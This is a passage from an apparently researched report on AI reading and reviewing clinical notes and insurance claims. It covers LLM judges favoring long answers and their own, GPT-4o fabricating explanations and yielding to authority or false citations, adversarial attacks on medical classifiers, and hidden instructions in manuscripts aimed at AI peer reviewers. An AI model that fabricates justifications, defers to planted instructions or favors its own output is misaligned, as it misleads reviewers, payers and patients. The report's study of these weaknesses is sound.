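Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use*, removed text from real records instead of adding it. Their program, TRACE, uses the record system's logs of which templates and earlier notes went into each note, and also searches for repeated passages. It deletes template text and keeps only the first copy of anything pasted. It removed 47.3% of the text in the full charts of 1,000 Stanford patients.

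They then gave models the original and shortened notes. One task was to find 13 conditions in the records of liver transplant patients, and another was to find seven facts about a pregnancy or birth. With the shortened notes, the average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false findings, rose by 0.004 in the first task and fell by 0.009 in the second. For predictions of heavy bleeding after birth, readmission and five-year survival, the changes ranged from −0.011 to +0.018. The researchers set their limit for an acceptable loss, 0.05, after seeing initial results, but all the changes are well within it.

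This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that copied text and boilerplate did little harm. Word-for-word repetition seems mainly to cost money, because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads. Cahoon and colleagues estimate that a large academic center running one query per patient encounter would save $1.00 million to $13.58 million over three years, depending on the model's price.

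Neither study had a model judge how well established a diagnosis was. Copies of a mistaken line, like the one about Ruth's vascular disease, could mislead a reviewer on that question. TRACE wouldn't reliably remove such copies, because it ignores matches shorter than 50 characters and many diagnoses are shorter. It would also leave most AI summaries in place, since they paraphrase earlier notes instead of copying them. Those summaries were the inserts that made the output worse in the Australian experiment.

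### An early warning about codes and synonyms

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) considers deliberate attempts to influence a reader, whereas padding and overcalls can be unintentional. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model give a wrong answer. The researchers changed a photograph of a harmless mole so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. An image classifier had been more than 99% confident that the mole was benign, but after the change it was completely confident that the mole was malignant.

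Finlayson and colleagues expected insurance claims to attract similar attacks, because providers had for years shaped their records to influence payers. For example, the Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to deny that combination. It suggested billing instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Every code on the revised claim could be true, even though the doctor chose the codes for their effect on the payer. Finlayson and colleagues warned that software could find such combinations automatically.

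In their hypothetical text example, an insurer's model rates a patient's risk of opioid abuse as high when the doctor's note says "back pain" and "alcohol abuse", but low when it says "lumbago" and "alcohol dependence". They pointed out that a doctor could have a good motive for changing the wording, such as being certain that the patient needed the drug and expecting the model to refuse it. At the time, nobody had found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care.

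Current language models are trained on far more text than those older classifiers, so swapping in a synonym is probably less effective now. Features such as the text's length, its apparent source and the reasons it gives may affect them more.

### Length and AI authorship

Models that grade medical answers tend to favor long ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions that American doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote each. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjusting for which model wrote it and where it appeared in the list. In simulated consultations with patients, the gain was 1.66 to 3.00 places.

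The researchers didn't lengthen answers while keeping their content the same, so this was only an association. Longer answers may have been better, and completeness was one of the five grading criteria. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show that the rankings were wrong.

*The Unreliable Judges* compared 71 human experts with six language models. The models' scores rose with an answer's length and variety of vocabulary, but the experts' scores didn't. Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and others, possibly part of the same project, in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions. At least some of the preference for length is therefore unrelated to quality.

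In the ranking study, models also clearly favored their own answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 positions across models. Removing the grading criteria left the gap about the same. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced it by only 0.09 positions, so the preference probably comes from style or reasoning rather than names.

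If AI reviewers behave similarly, a note might benefit when the same model drafts and reviews it. A broader preference for AI-written text would instead put any doctor who types her own notes at a disadvantage, whichever scribe her competitors use. Ansari and colleagues couldn't test for this broader preference because all of their answers came from models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed earlier experiments and found a general preference for AI text but no detectable extra preference for a model's own. The two studies conflict on self-preference, and neither used clinical notes.

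Labels can also have the opposite effect. *The Silent Judge* (2025) and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached different source labels to answers to general questions. Judges favored answers labeled as an expert's, followed by those labeled as an unspecified human's, an AI's and an unknown source's. On one set of questions, such labels shifted GPT-4o's choices by 4 to 7 percentage points. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that judges scored text higher under a human name than under an AI's.

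An AI reviewer might therefore trust a correct note less if it is marked as AI-drafted, but might favor the same text for its style if the label is missing. The reviewer's explanation probably wouldn't reveal either effect, because the judges almost never mentioned the labels when they gave their reasons.

### Authority and plausible reasons

Medical experiments offer more direct evidence on persuasion. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used 308 multiple-choice questions at the level of American medical licensing exams. For each question, they changed only what a doctor said about the patient's case.

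The doctor's stated rank noticeably affected how often the models adopted the doctor's answer. When GPT-4o and the doctor disagreed, the model switched to a medical student's answer 2.0% of the time and a specialist's 12.8% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 3.5% and 14.4%. Rank had less effect on the third model, Qwen3.7-plus. GPT-4o's rate was 18.8% when the doctor was said to have diagnosed all nine earlier cases correctly and 0.8% when the doctor was said to have diagnosed none correctly, although the model never saw those cases.

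GPT-4o also responded to where the doctor worked, following 6.6% of conflicting answers from doctors at a leading academic center and 2.8% from doctors at a rural hospital. Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sensitive to the doctor's institution. If a payer's model responded to letterheads as GPT-4o did, rural practices would find it harder to win a correct appeal.

Explanations had a far larger effect than rank. In this part of the experiment, GPT-4o answered first, and a doctor then told it that it was wrong and proposed another answer, sometimes with an explanation. GPT-4o had fabricated the explanations for wrong answers earlier, when the researchers told it that those answers were correct.

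| What the doctor's message included | Correct answers GPT-4o abandoned for the doctor's wrong one | Wrong answers GPT-4o corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 1.2% | 19.6% |
| Professional authority | 3.8% | 28.3% |
| An explanation | 31.2% | 93.5% |
| Authority and an explanation | 38.7% | 97.8% |

The right-hand column is a reason not to build a reviewer that ignores arguments. GPT-4o initially answered 216 of the 308 questions correctly. If a doctor always argued for the right answer, and the model kept the answers that were already right, its total would rise to about 302. If the doctor always argued for a wrong answer, the total would drop to about 149. On these figures, listening to explanations improves the result as long as more than about 44% of them support the right answer:

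(216 − 149) ÷ (302 − 149) = 44%

Most doctors easily meet that standard in ordinary practice. Disputed claims may be different, because payment gives authors a reason to argue for a particular answer and AI can write an explanation for either side. A payer would need to know what share of the arguments it receives are right, and that share could fall as they become easier to write.

GPT-4o was also more likely to abandon a correct answer when several people agreed on a wrong one. It changed 1.4% of its correct answers when one doctor named a wrong answer, 22.0% when three doctors did, and 24.1% when a hospital review committee did. Adding a sentence that said the current clinical guideline supported the model's original answer reduced all of these rates to 1.3% or less. The model could not check whether the guideline existed, so a false reference to a guideline could also protect a wrong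 answer in an insurer's review.

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tested citations on a larger scale, with 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Adding a citation, real or fabricated, made seven models produce false statements more often. The increase was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. The journal's prestige made almost no difference, which suggests that the models responded more to the presence of a citation than to its quality.

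*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that grade answers about images. Ordinary plausible explanations shifted the models' judgments about as much as deliberate attempts to persuade did. A doctor who sincerely argues for a mistaken diagnosis could therefore mislead an AI reviewer about as much as one who is trying to upcode.

None of these experiments is a good model of claims review. In the exam questions, the facts of the case were complete, and the doctor's message could only interpret them. In a claim, the practice supplies both the facts and the argument, so a persuasive author has more ways to influence the reviewer. On the other hand, an insurer can instruct its model to look for particular evidence, such as a test result, instead of choosing which opinion to believe. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a confident tone,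 so they can't show how much more persuasive "progressively worsening" is than "perhaps a bit worse" in an otherwise identical note.

### Deciding whole claims

*InsClaimBench* (2026), from Fudan and Nanjing universities, asked six models to decide insurance claims but did not test the effect of persuasive text. The models received 3,780 car, property and health insurance files that a language model had generated from claim materials and insurance rules. In a sample of the files, human claims experts matched the reference decision on whether to pay 96.8% of the time. For medical claims, the models matched it only 65% to 74% of the time, and all six did worse on these than on any other type of claim.

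The models were much better at the individual steps. They judged whether a single rule applied with up to 95.5% accuracy. An average file required about 23 such judgments, and if errors were independent, that accuracy would produce a file without any mistakes only about a third of the time:

0.955²³ = 35%

The best model got every rule right in 36.9% of files, close to that figure. So a reviewer that looks reliable when an insurer tests it one question at a time can still make many mistakes on complete claims.

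The researchers also changed selected facts in each file and left the rest alone. Some changes should have reversed an intermediate decision, such as whether the policy covered the loss. In 29% to 40% of these cases, models that had decided the original version correctly failed to reverse the decision. Some AI reviewers may therefore overlook a fact that decides the claim even if nobody has tried to hide it.

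Other evidence suggests that AI graders can be lenient with medical answers. In *CLExEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini passed nearly half of the answers that physicians agreed were failures, and the other judges passed even more. GPT-4o-mini is a small, older model, however, and it was grading medical reasoning rather than claims. A payer would learn more from an experiment that combined these designs, keeping the patient and the facts the same in every version of a claim and changing only the length, wording or authorship of the note, but no such experiment seems to exist.

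### Authorization letters written by AI

AI reviewers are most likely to encounter persuasive AI writing in prior authorization letters. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, Awan and Raza (2026) tested how well models write them. They invented 45 patients in five specialties, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write a letter for every patient, and scored each of the 135 letters out of 12. The criteria included accuracy, the argument for treatment, the history of failed treatments and whether the letter anticipated the insurer's likely objection.

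All three models scored close to the maximum, averaging 11.69 for GPT-4o, 11.82 for Gemini and 11.98 for Claude, even though the researchers had deliberately left the insurer's criteria out of the prompt. The models differed most in anticipating objections. When an insurer was likely to require cheaper treatments first, Claude fully addressed that requirement in 15 of 16 letters, Gemini in 14 and GPT-4o in eight.

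The letters were weaker on administrative details. None of GPT-4o's letters included the billing code for the treatment, and only about half of the other letters did. Few stated how long the authorization should last. A practice's own software could probably add this information from its records, so these gaps may be temporary.

Awan and Raza found no invented clinical facts, which is encouraging but limited evidence because the prompt supplied every fact the letter needed and the researchers checked only five letters in detail. A model working from an incomplete chart would have more opportunity to invent a missing treatment or date. The scoring may also have been generous. An automated system assigned the first scores, and a manual audit led to 62 corrections, all upward, because the auditors were looking for credit the system had missed.

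No insurer or AI reviewer read the letters, so the study didn't test whether they would win approval. The study also didn't compare them with letters by doctors, or compare letters for patients with strong and weak cases. The last comparison would help a payer most, because it could show whether a strong case still produces a better letter than a weak one.

Letter length could also matter. Claude's letters averaged 610 words and GPT-4o's 372, and the longer ones more often cited clinical trials or the drug's official approval. A human reviewer might value that information, but an AI reviewer with the preferences found in other experiments might also favor the longer letter for its length and citations, even if the patient's case was no stronger.

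### How authors adapt to machine readers

Laboratory experiments can show that wording affects a model, but not whether real authors will exploit this. Company filings provide evidence that they do. By 2016, machines made more than three-quarters of the downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports, and investors were using software to judge the reports' tone. The finance researcher Sean Cao and colleagues studied how companies responded.

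The study's strongest evidence comes from a change in the word lists that software used to measure tone. Early programs often counted words on a general list of negative terms, which included ordinary accounting words such as "liability". In 2011, two finance researchers published a list designed for financial reports. Companies whose filings had many machine readers then reduced their use of words on the new list, compared with companies that had fewer machine readers. They didn't cut back in the same way on words that appeared only on the old list.

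General optimism can't easily explain this pattern, because optimistic managers would have avoided negative words on both lists. The companies seem to have written for the method investors' software used. They could do this without stating anything false, since a report can describe the same loss in milder language. This resembles the advice Finlayson and colleagues found about metabolic syndrome, and the forum comment warning doctors not to write that a patient is medically ready for discharge. But companies publish their reports for all investors and face lawsuits over misleading statements, so the size of their response is a poor guide to how much medical practices will change their notes.

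In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research manuscripts, by authors at 14 institutions in eight countries, contained hidden instructions for AI tools to review them favorably. Human readers wouldn't normally notice the instructions, but some of the researchers who review manuscripts for journals and conferences before publication had begun to give the job to language models.

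One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. That might excuse an instruction that only exposed the use of AI, but these were requests for praise. Unlike milder wording in a company report, they had no legitimate purpose for a human reader. It isn't known whether they changed any real review, and 17 manuscripts are a tiny share of those posted online. No comparable case involving medical claims seems to be public.

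## Lawsuits, audits and insurers' countermeasures

Claims data can show that a plan or hospital recorded more diagnoses, but seldom who wanted them recorded or why. Lawsuits are better evidence on those points because whistleblowers and investigators reveal bonus schemes, internal audits and instructions to staff. Most of the cases here rest on the False Claims Act, a federal law against knowingly obtaining government money with false claims. Private individuals can sue under it on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered.

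The cases differ in how much has been proven. A complaint gives one side's allegations. A settlement usually ends the dispute without deciding whether the allegations were true, and a company may settle just to avoid a long trial. An admission or a regulator's finding is firmer evidence.

| Company | Date | Amount | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion | January 2020 | $145 million | Admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker; settled the civil allegations |
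| Kaiser Permanente affiliates | January 2026 | $556 million | Settlement, no finding of liability |
| Aetna | March 2026 | $117.7 million | Settlement, no finding of liability |
| Cigna | March 2026 | $80,000 | Finding by Maryland's insurance regulator, with Cigna's consent |
| UnitedHealthcare | May 2026 | At least $100 million alleged | Lawsuit, which the company disputes |

### Diagnoses added months after the visit

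Kaiser Permanente combines health plans with the medical groups that treat their members, an arrangement in which Geruso and Layton found heavier coding. The Department of Justice's *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes the government's allegations about Kaiser's conduct in California and Colorado from 2009 to 2018. Kaiser allegedly searched patients' medical histories for diagnoses it hadn't yet submitted to Medicare for risk adjustment, then sent doctors queries urging them to add those diagnoses to the records of past visits through addenda. The queries often came months after the visit, and sometimes more than a year.

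The government also alleged that Kaiser set goals for each doctor and facility, singled out those who fell short, and tied bonuses to the results. Kaiser's doctors allegedly warned that these were false claims, and its compliance office found inappropriate addenda in its audits. Kaiser didn't admit liability. It said the settlement concerned "historical Medicare Advantage documentation practices", according to a statement quoted in the Contra Costa Herald's *Kaiser Permanente affiliates pay $556M to resolve False Claims Act allegations* (2026).

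The government objected that the doctors hadn't considered or addressed the added diagnoses at the visits in question, though many of the diagnoses may have been accurate. Medicare requires a face-to-face visit to support each diagnosis, and for an outpatient visit, the condition must have required or affected the patient's care, treatment or management. Ruth may well have the vascular disease in her old hospital letter. But nobody mentioned it when she came about her numb feet, so if it played no part in her care that day, her doctor couldn't properly add it to that visit's record. The claim would then be invalid even if a scan of her arteries proved the diagnosis.

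A coding assistant also searches old records and prompts the doctor. That doesn't make the software unlawful, but it could remove the clue that made the alleged scheme easy to see. An addendum dated eight months after a visit stands out in an audit. An AI scribe that draws on diagnoses already in the chart can put the same condition into the first draft, which the doctor signs the same day. An auditor then couldn't tell from the date whether the doctor treated the condition or the software carried it over.

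So far, no public False Claims Act settlement or judgment seems to depend on an AI-drafted note. That is weak evidence that such notes are accurate, because these cases take so long. One whistleblower suit against Kaiser, filed in 2013 according to its case number, was settled thirteen years later. A dispute over notes that doctors signed in 2025 could easily last into the 2030s.

The $556 million is a negotiated sum, so it can't be turned into a count of false diagnoses either. The whistleblowers, two former Kaiser employees, receive $95 million of it, or about 17%. Rewards of that size help explain why legal cases reveal methods that outside researchers can't see.

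### An alert that a drug company paid for

Practice Fusion, which made electronic health record software, is the clearest precedent for a vendor influencing doctors' decisions on behalf of another company. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion solicited nearly $1 million from a major opioid company for an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion promoted the deal as a good return on investment. It admitted this conduct in a deferred prosecution agreement and paid more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture.

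Practice Fusion also settled, without a finding, government allegations about thirteen other sponsored alerts. Drug companies allegedly chose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them to doctors, and in some cases drafted the wording. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing such alerts between 2014 and 2019, though that doesn't show how many they would have written anyway.

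The hospital that buys a coding assistant is usually also the party that gains from the extra codes, so unlike in the Practice Fusion case, there may be no hidden sponsor and no kickback. But coding software has the same three settings (the guideline, the trigger and the wording), and each can change how often a diagnosis reaches the chart. Reading individual notes would hardly reveal this, because every prescription or diagnosis has a doctor's name on it. Practice Fusion's agreement instead required an independent organization to review each sponsored alert before the company could use it.

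### Insurers accused of the same thing

Insurers that complain about hospitals' coding also earn more when patients' records show more illness, if the government pays them by risk score. The Department of Justice's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* describes Aetna's review of medical charts for payment year 2015. Aetna paid coders to list every condition the charts supported. It allegedly used the results to claim more money for diagnoses it hadn't submitted, but not to withdraw submitted diagnoses that the coders couldn't support, and kept the payments for them.

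Suppose a plan's chart review finds 100 missing diagnoses and 60 unsupported ones, each worth $2,000 a year (all figures are invented). The plan would gain $80,000 a year if it added the missing diagnoses and deleted the unsupported ones, but $200,000 if it only made the additions. Every added diagnosis would be accurate, so an auditor who sampled only the additions would find nothing wrong.

Aetna also settled allegations about morbid obesity codes for payment years 2018 to 2023. The codes were inconsistent with the patients' recorded body mass index (BMI), which is calculated from height and weight. The usual threshold is a BMI of 40, or 35 with a related illness, so the code would be wrong for a woman 1.65 meters tall who weighs 82 kilograms, whose BMI is 30. This contradiction is much easier to find than most because the diagnosis and the BMI are in the same chart. The whistleblower was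 a former Aetna auditor of risk-adjustment coding.

The Massachusetts lawsuit concerns MassHealth, the state's Medicaid program for people with low incomes. UnitedHealthcare runs a MassHealth plan for members aged 65 and over, and the state pays it according to three levels of need, based on an assessment in the member's home. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Sues United Healthcare for Defrauding MassHealth Out of $100 Million* (2026) alleges that the company reported depression or anxiety in members who had not been diagnosed with or treated for either. The company also allegedly placed members who didn't qualify in the highest level, and reported that members needed daily skilled nursing when most of them neither needed nor received it. It allegedly found many of the wrong classifications in internal reviews in 2018 and 2019 but didn't repay the state.

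State AG Report adds that the complaint cites too few nurses, copied-and-pasted assessments and fewer quality checks. If the complaint is right, copied text would have helped to raise payments well before AI drafted any notes. UnitedHealthcare told GBH (2026) that the suit was "meritless" and misdescribed the program.

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) uses these cases to argue that insurers "want it both ways". According to Bloomberg Law's *Kaiser Settles Medicare Fraud Allegations for $556 Million* (2026), Cigna paid $172 million in 2023 to resolve Medicare Advantage allegations similar to Kaiser's. Cigna later cut doctors' visit codes. An insurer could use the same AI model to search its members' charts for missing diagnoses and to challenge doctors' bills, and would have reason to set a lower standard of proof for the first task.

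### What a doctor has to know

The False Claims Act applies to people who act knowingly, meaning that they actually know the information is false, deliberately ignore whether it is true, or recklessly disregard whether it is true. The government doesn't have to prove a specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the test is what the defendant actually knew and believed, not what a reasonable person might have believed. A plausible reading of the rules that a lawyer comes up with later therefore doesn't protect someone who believed at the time that the claim was false.

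Suppose an AI draft says that Ruth's doctor started a new drug, when the doctor had only mentioned it as an option, so the practice bills Medicare for a level 4 visit instead of a level 3. If the doctor read the draft with ordinary care and missed the error, the practice has to return about $40 once it finds out, but the doctor hasn't violated the Act. If the doctor noticed the error and signed anyway, the doctor had actual knowledge.

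The harder case is a doctor who signs thirty drafts at the end of the day without opening them. The government would have a strong argument for reckless disregard if she has seen the scribe invent prescriptions, and a weaker one if she knows of no errors. No court seems to have decided how little checking of an AI draft counts as reckless. The record system may log how long she had each draft open, so there could be better evidence of her checking than there was for dictated notes.

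Managers can also be liable, because the Act covers people who cause others to submit false claims. If a hospital's compliance team finds that most of an assistant's suggested diagnoses fail review, and the hospital responds by ending the reviews, that could be deliberate ignorance. The alleged warnings inside Kaiser matter for the same reason. Keeping an overpayment can also violate the Act, even if the original claim was an honest mistake. Medicare generally requires providers to report and return an overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, with extra time for an investigation.

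The False Claims Act allows triple damages plus a penalty of more than $10,000 per claim. A practice that knowingly billed 1,000 visits one level too high would gain about $40,000 and could in theory owe over $10 million. Settlements are normally far smaller, and most small overpayments never reach a court. An unsupported sentence in a note can come from a careful doctor or a reckless one, so an AI reviewer that finds one can question the code but has no basis for calling it fraud.

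### Cutting the code without reading the note

The False Claims Act protects government money, and a private insurer wouldn't sue over forty dollars. Several insurers have instead turned to downcoding, paying a claim at a lower level than the practice billed. Cigna's R49 policy took effect on October 1, 2025. It covers level 4 and 5 office visits and the two highest levels of outpatient consultation, and lowers the code by one level.

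Cigna's downcoding policy applies to doctors who, in Cigna's view, consistently bill high levels when the main diagnosis, such as earache or sore throat, and other information on the claim don't indicate them (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). Cigna expected the policy not to affect almost 99% of its network's clinicians, including more than 97% of those who bill levels 4 and 5. *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans*, from Becker's, lists exemptions for babies under one, some transplants and other complex conditions, and behavioral health providers.

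The American Academy of Family Physicians, for which Cantrell works, objects that a diagnosis on a claim can't show the right level. Since 2021, the level has depended on decision making or total time, and Cigna hasn't yet read the note that contains the evidence for both. If Ruth comes in with a sore throat and the doctor also changes her diabetes treatment, the claim may make the visit look simpler than it was. The American Medical Association (2025) asked Cigna to rescind the policy because it conflicts with the coding guidelines. By contrast, the Blue Cross plan that challenged one hospital system's anemia codes at least reviewed cases with an obstetrician.

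A doctor with five or more downcoded claims can ask to bypass the policy. Cigna then reviews a sample of notes and grants the request if the notes support at least 80% of the claims it had cut. That threshold is high, because without appeals the cuts reduce the total payment error only if more than half of the claims were wrong. Suppose Cigna cuts 100 of a doctor's level 4 claims and the notes support 70 of them, so the doctor fails the test. At Medicare's rates, used here for simplicity, cutting all 100 underpays the doctor by $2,829 (70 × $40.42), while paying all 100 as billed would overpay by $1,213 (30 × $40.42).

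Practices could correct this by appealing individual claims, but an appeal often costs more than it recovers. Hardy (2026), in *Are payors downcoding your evaluation and management services?*, estimates the loss at $15 to $75 per claim and reports that many practices don't appeal for that reason. Some payers also record the cut as an ordinary contractual adjustment, so a practice may never notice it. Hardy works for an accounting and consulting firm and recommends checking every payment. If an appeal takes $30 of staff time and recovers $40 when it succeeds, a practice has to win three out of four appeals to break even. A low appeal rate therefore doesn't show that the cuts were correct.

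### What regulators decided about downcoding

Maryland's regulator has made the clearest finding. In the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna confirmed that it adjusted codes based on its own assessment and left doctors to appeal with more information. State law limits how insurers can respond to a claim and doesn't allow them to change the code. Cigna agreed to pay an $80,000 penalty and to stop automatic reductions in Maryland within 30 days. The order concerns procedure and doesn't decide whether the doctors' original codes were right.

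Maryland still allows insurers to challenge codes. Under the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026), sent to all payers in April, an insurer that reasonably believes a code is wrong may dispute the claim and ask for the evidence it needs. If an audit shows a pattern of improper coding, the insurer can require the provider to attach records to its claims. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause*, Cigna answered that its policy affected only about 1% of the physicians in its network and that it would continue limited reviews within Maryland law.

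In California, Cigna postponed the policy for fully insured plans during a state review but kept offering it to employers that insure their own workers, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). Anthem Blue Cross delayed a similar program there. In a press release that the California Legislature cited in spring 2026, the state's doctors' association still described automatic downcoding as paused. A bill to restrict the practice stalled in committee on May 14, according to CalMatters' *AB 2431* (2026). Cigna doesn't appear to have withdrawn the policy nationally.

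Other states have passed laws limiting downcoding. Indiana's, signed in March 2026, bars downcoding based on a diagnosis alone and lets doctors appeal claims in batches, according to the American Medical Association's *State Advocacy Update* (2026). Batching makes appeals more worthwhile because doctors can contest many forty-dollar differences for the cost of one letter. An Illinois law that takes effect in 2028 requires a licensed physician to make all downcoding decisions, according to Hodges's *Pritzker signs downcoding regulation, other health bills* (2026).

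These rules protect doctors whose claims make their visits look simpler than they were. They also lead insurers to read more notes, because an insurer that can't lower a code based on the diagnosis has to request the record. The cheapest way to read thousands of records is with AI, so the decision depends more on the text that the doctor's software wrote.

### Medicare's cut to every plan

Medicare's main response to heavy coding by private plans is a uniform 5.9 percent cut to their risk scores. The cut requires no chart review and gives plans no individual diagnoses to appeal, but it works unevenly. For example, suppose three plans have identical members whose average score would be 1.00 under traditional Medicare's coding.

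| Plan's coding | Score before the cut | Score after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Same as traditional Medicare | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 10% heavier (about average) | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 20% heavier | 1.20 | 1.13 |

After the cut, the plan that codes like traditional Medicare is underpaid by 6%, while the plan that codes most heavily is still overpaid by 13%. The cut also barely reduces the reward for finding another diagnosis. Ruth's vascular disease adds $4,804 to her predicted spending before the cut and about $4,520 after it.

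The hospital association cites an earlier MedPAC figure of $40 billion in overpayments from coding in 2025, while MedPAC projects $22 billion for 2026. Part of the drop probably comes from a new risk model, phased in between 2024 and 2026, in which Medicare stopped paying for some diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often. Removing those diagnoses is closer to Frankel and Kartik's advice than a uniform cut, because it reduces the weight of the entries that are easiest to add. It can also lower payments to plans whose members really have those conditions.

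### Paying AI reviewers from the spending they prevent

Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) program began on January 1, 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies under contract to Medicare use AI to review prior authorization requests for a limited set of services, and a licensed clinician must approve any denial, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Providers who don't submit a request have their claims reviewed before payment.

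CMS bases a company's payment for a denial in that later review on the amount Medicare would otherwise have spent, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for accuracy and timeliness. But records that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a freedom of information request show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Even with a 10% cut, a company would earn more if the looser standard that caused its low score raised denied spending by more than about 11% (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11). Medicare can also demand a corrective plan, which may deter companies more than the payment cut does.

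In the first three months, two of the companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a corrective action plan. A high denial rate doesn't by itself prove that the decisions were wrong, because Medicare chose these services for their high risk of waste. Data on reversals would be more informative, but they will be hard to interpret. DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, or after a denial in the prepayment review. Some providers who disagree with a refusal won't risk performing the service unpaid, so their cases will never appear in the appeal figures.

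*New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a critical report from Senator Cantwell's office, found longer waits using data from 16 hospitals in Washington State. In a June 2026 letter released by Representative DelBene's office, members of Congress were still asking Medicare for each state's approval, denial and appeal figures.

Any savings in the first year will probably be modest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that the selected services account for a small share of Medicare spending, and that skin substitutes, which cover wounds, make up the vast majority of that share. Spending on them grew mainly because prices rose, and refusing some requests doesn't directly lower the price of the rest. No published results yet show whether WISeR's AI reviewers distinguish necessary from unnecessary care better than Medicare's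 existing human reviewers.

### Costs on both sides

Health systems and insurers at PHTI's January 2026 workshop agreed that AI might lower each organization's paperwork costs without lowering the total. Some called the automated exchanges over prior authorization "bot wars". A provider complained that a review queue kept growing because "Bots don't get tired of asking questions". PHTI found no evidence that the average cost per claim, including the cost of the AI, had fallen.

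Total costs can rise even when AI makes each message much cheaper, if it also leads to more messages. By PHTI's estimates, one round of prior authorization costs the two sides a combined $70 or so. If AI halved that to $35 but the average request went from two rounds to five, the total would rise from $140 to $175, before software costs. The same could happen with downcoding if appeals that used to take $30 of staff time cost $5 and practices began to contest every cut.

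One proposal is to decide coverage requests during the visit. In a pilot at Cleveland Clinic, Optum Rx, a company that manages drug benefits, reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information when its software checked requests in real time. These are the company's own figures, and PHTI considers the trials to date too narrow to justify scaling up the approach. Another proposal at the workshop was for insurers to skip the review if providers accept a lower price.

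Participants generally supported adjusting prices in response to heavier coding, but PHTI warns that insurers' responses may disproportionately harm providers without AI tools. Suppose two practices each bill 1,000 visits, half at level 3 and half at level 4, and earn $115,400 each at Medicare's 2026 rates. The first adopts a scribe and bills 600 visits at level 4. If the payer then lowers every rate by 1.7% to return its total spending to the earlier level, the second practice earns 1.7% less, even though its billing hasn't changed.

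| | Before | After the scribe | After the rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with the scribe | $115,400 | $119,442 | $117,386 |
| Practice without it | $115,400 | $115,400 | $113,414 |

The second practice loses about $2,000 even though its patients, work and notes haven't changed. It loses the same amount whether or not the first practice's new codes are correct. If nine in ten practices had adopted the scribe, the rate cut would be 3.1% and the loss about $3,500. If the shift were as small as the one at UCSF, perhaps one visit in 30, these losses would be about a third as large.

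Programs that single out heavy billers, such as Cigna's, largely avoid this problem. But they compare doctors with their peers, and the comparison becomes less useful as more peers adopt the same software. If a scribe's default settings raise every practice's share of level 4 visits by ten points, no practice stands out, and the insurer's only remaining option is the uniform cut. PHTI also suggests paying lower prices to practices whose coding rises suddenly. This would spare practices that changed nothing, but it would also penalize a practice that had under-documented for years and then began to record its work correctly.

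## How an AI reviewer should weigh a single record

A rate cut or an automatic downcode saves an insurer from reading records, but neither can separate a practice that has begun to record its work properly from one that exaggerates. Someone has to read the individual record for that, and the first reader is increasingly a model. No insurer seems to have published a test of a complete method for such a reader, but research on parts of the task supports a procedure with seven steps:

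1. Treat the record as testimony, and never as instructions.
2. Extract the factual claims, with their dates, before judging any of them.
3. Merge repeated text, so that a claim copied ten times counts once.
4. Trace each claim to its first source.
5. Look for corroboration, meaning support from a source the author couldn't cheaply alter.
6. Judge the claims against stated criteria.
7. Send conflicts to a person.

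The order matters because a mistake at one step carries into the next. For example, a reviewer that weighs the evidence before merging the copies counts each copy as separate evidence.

### Testimony and claims

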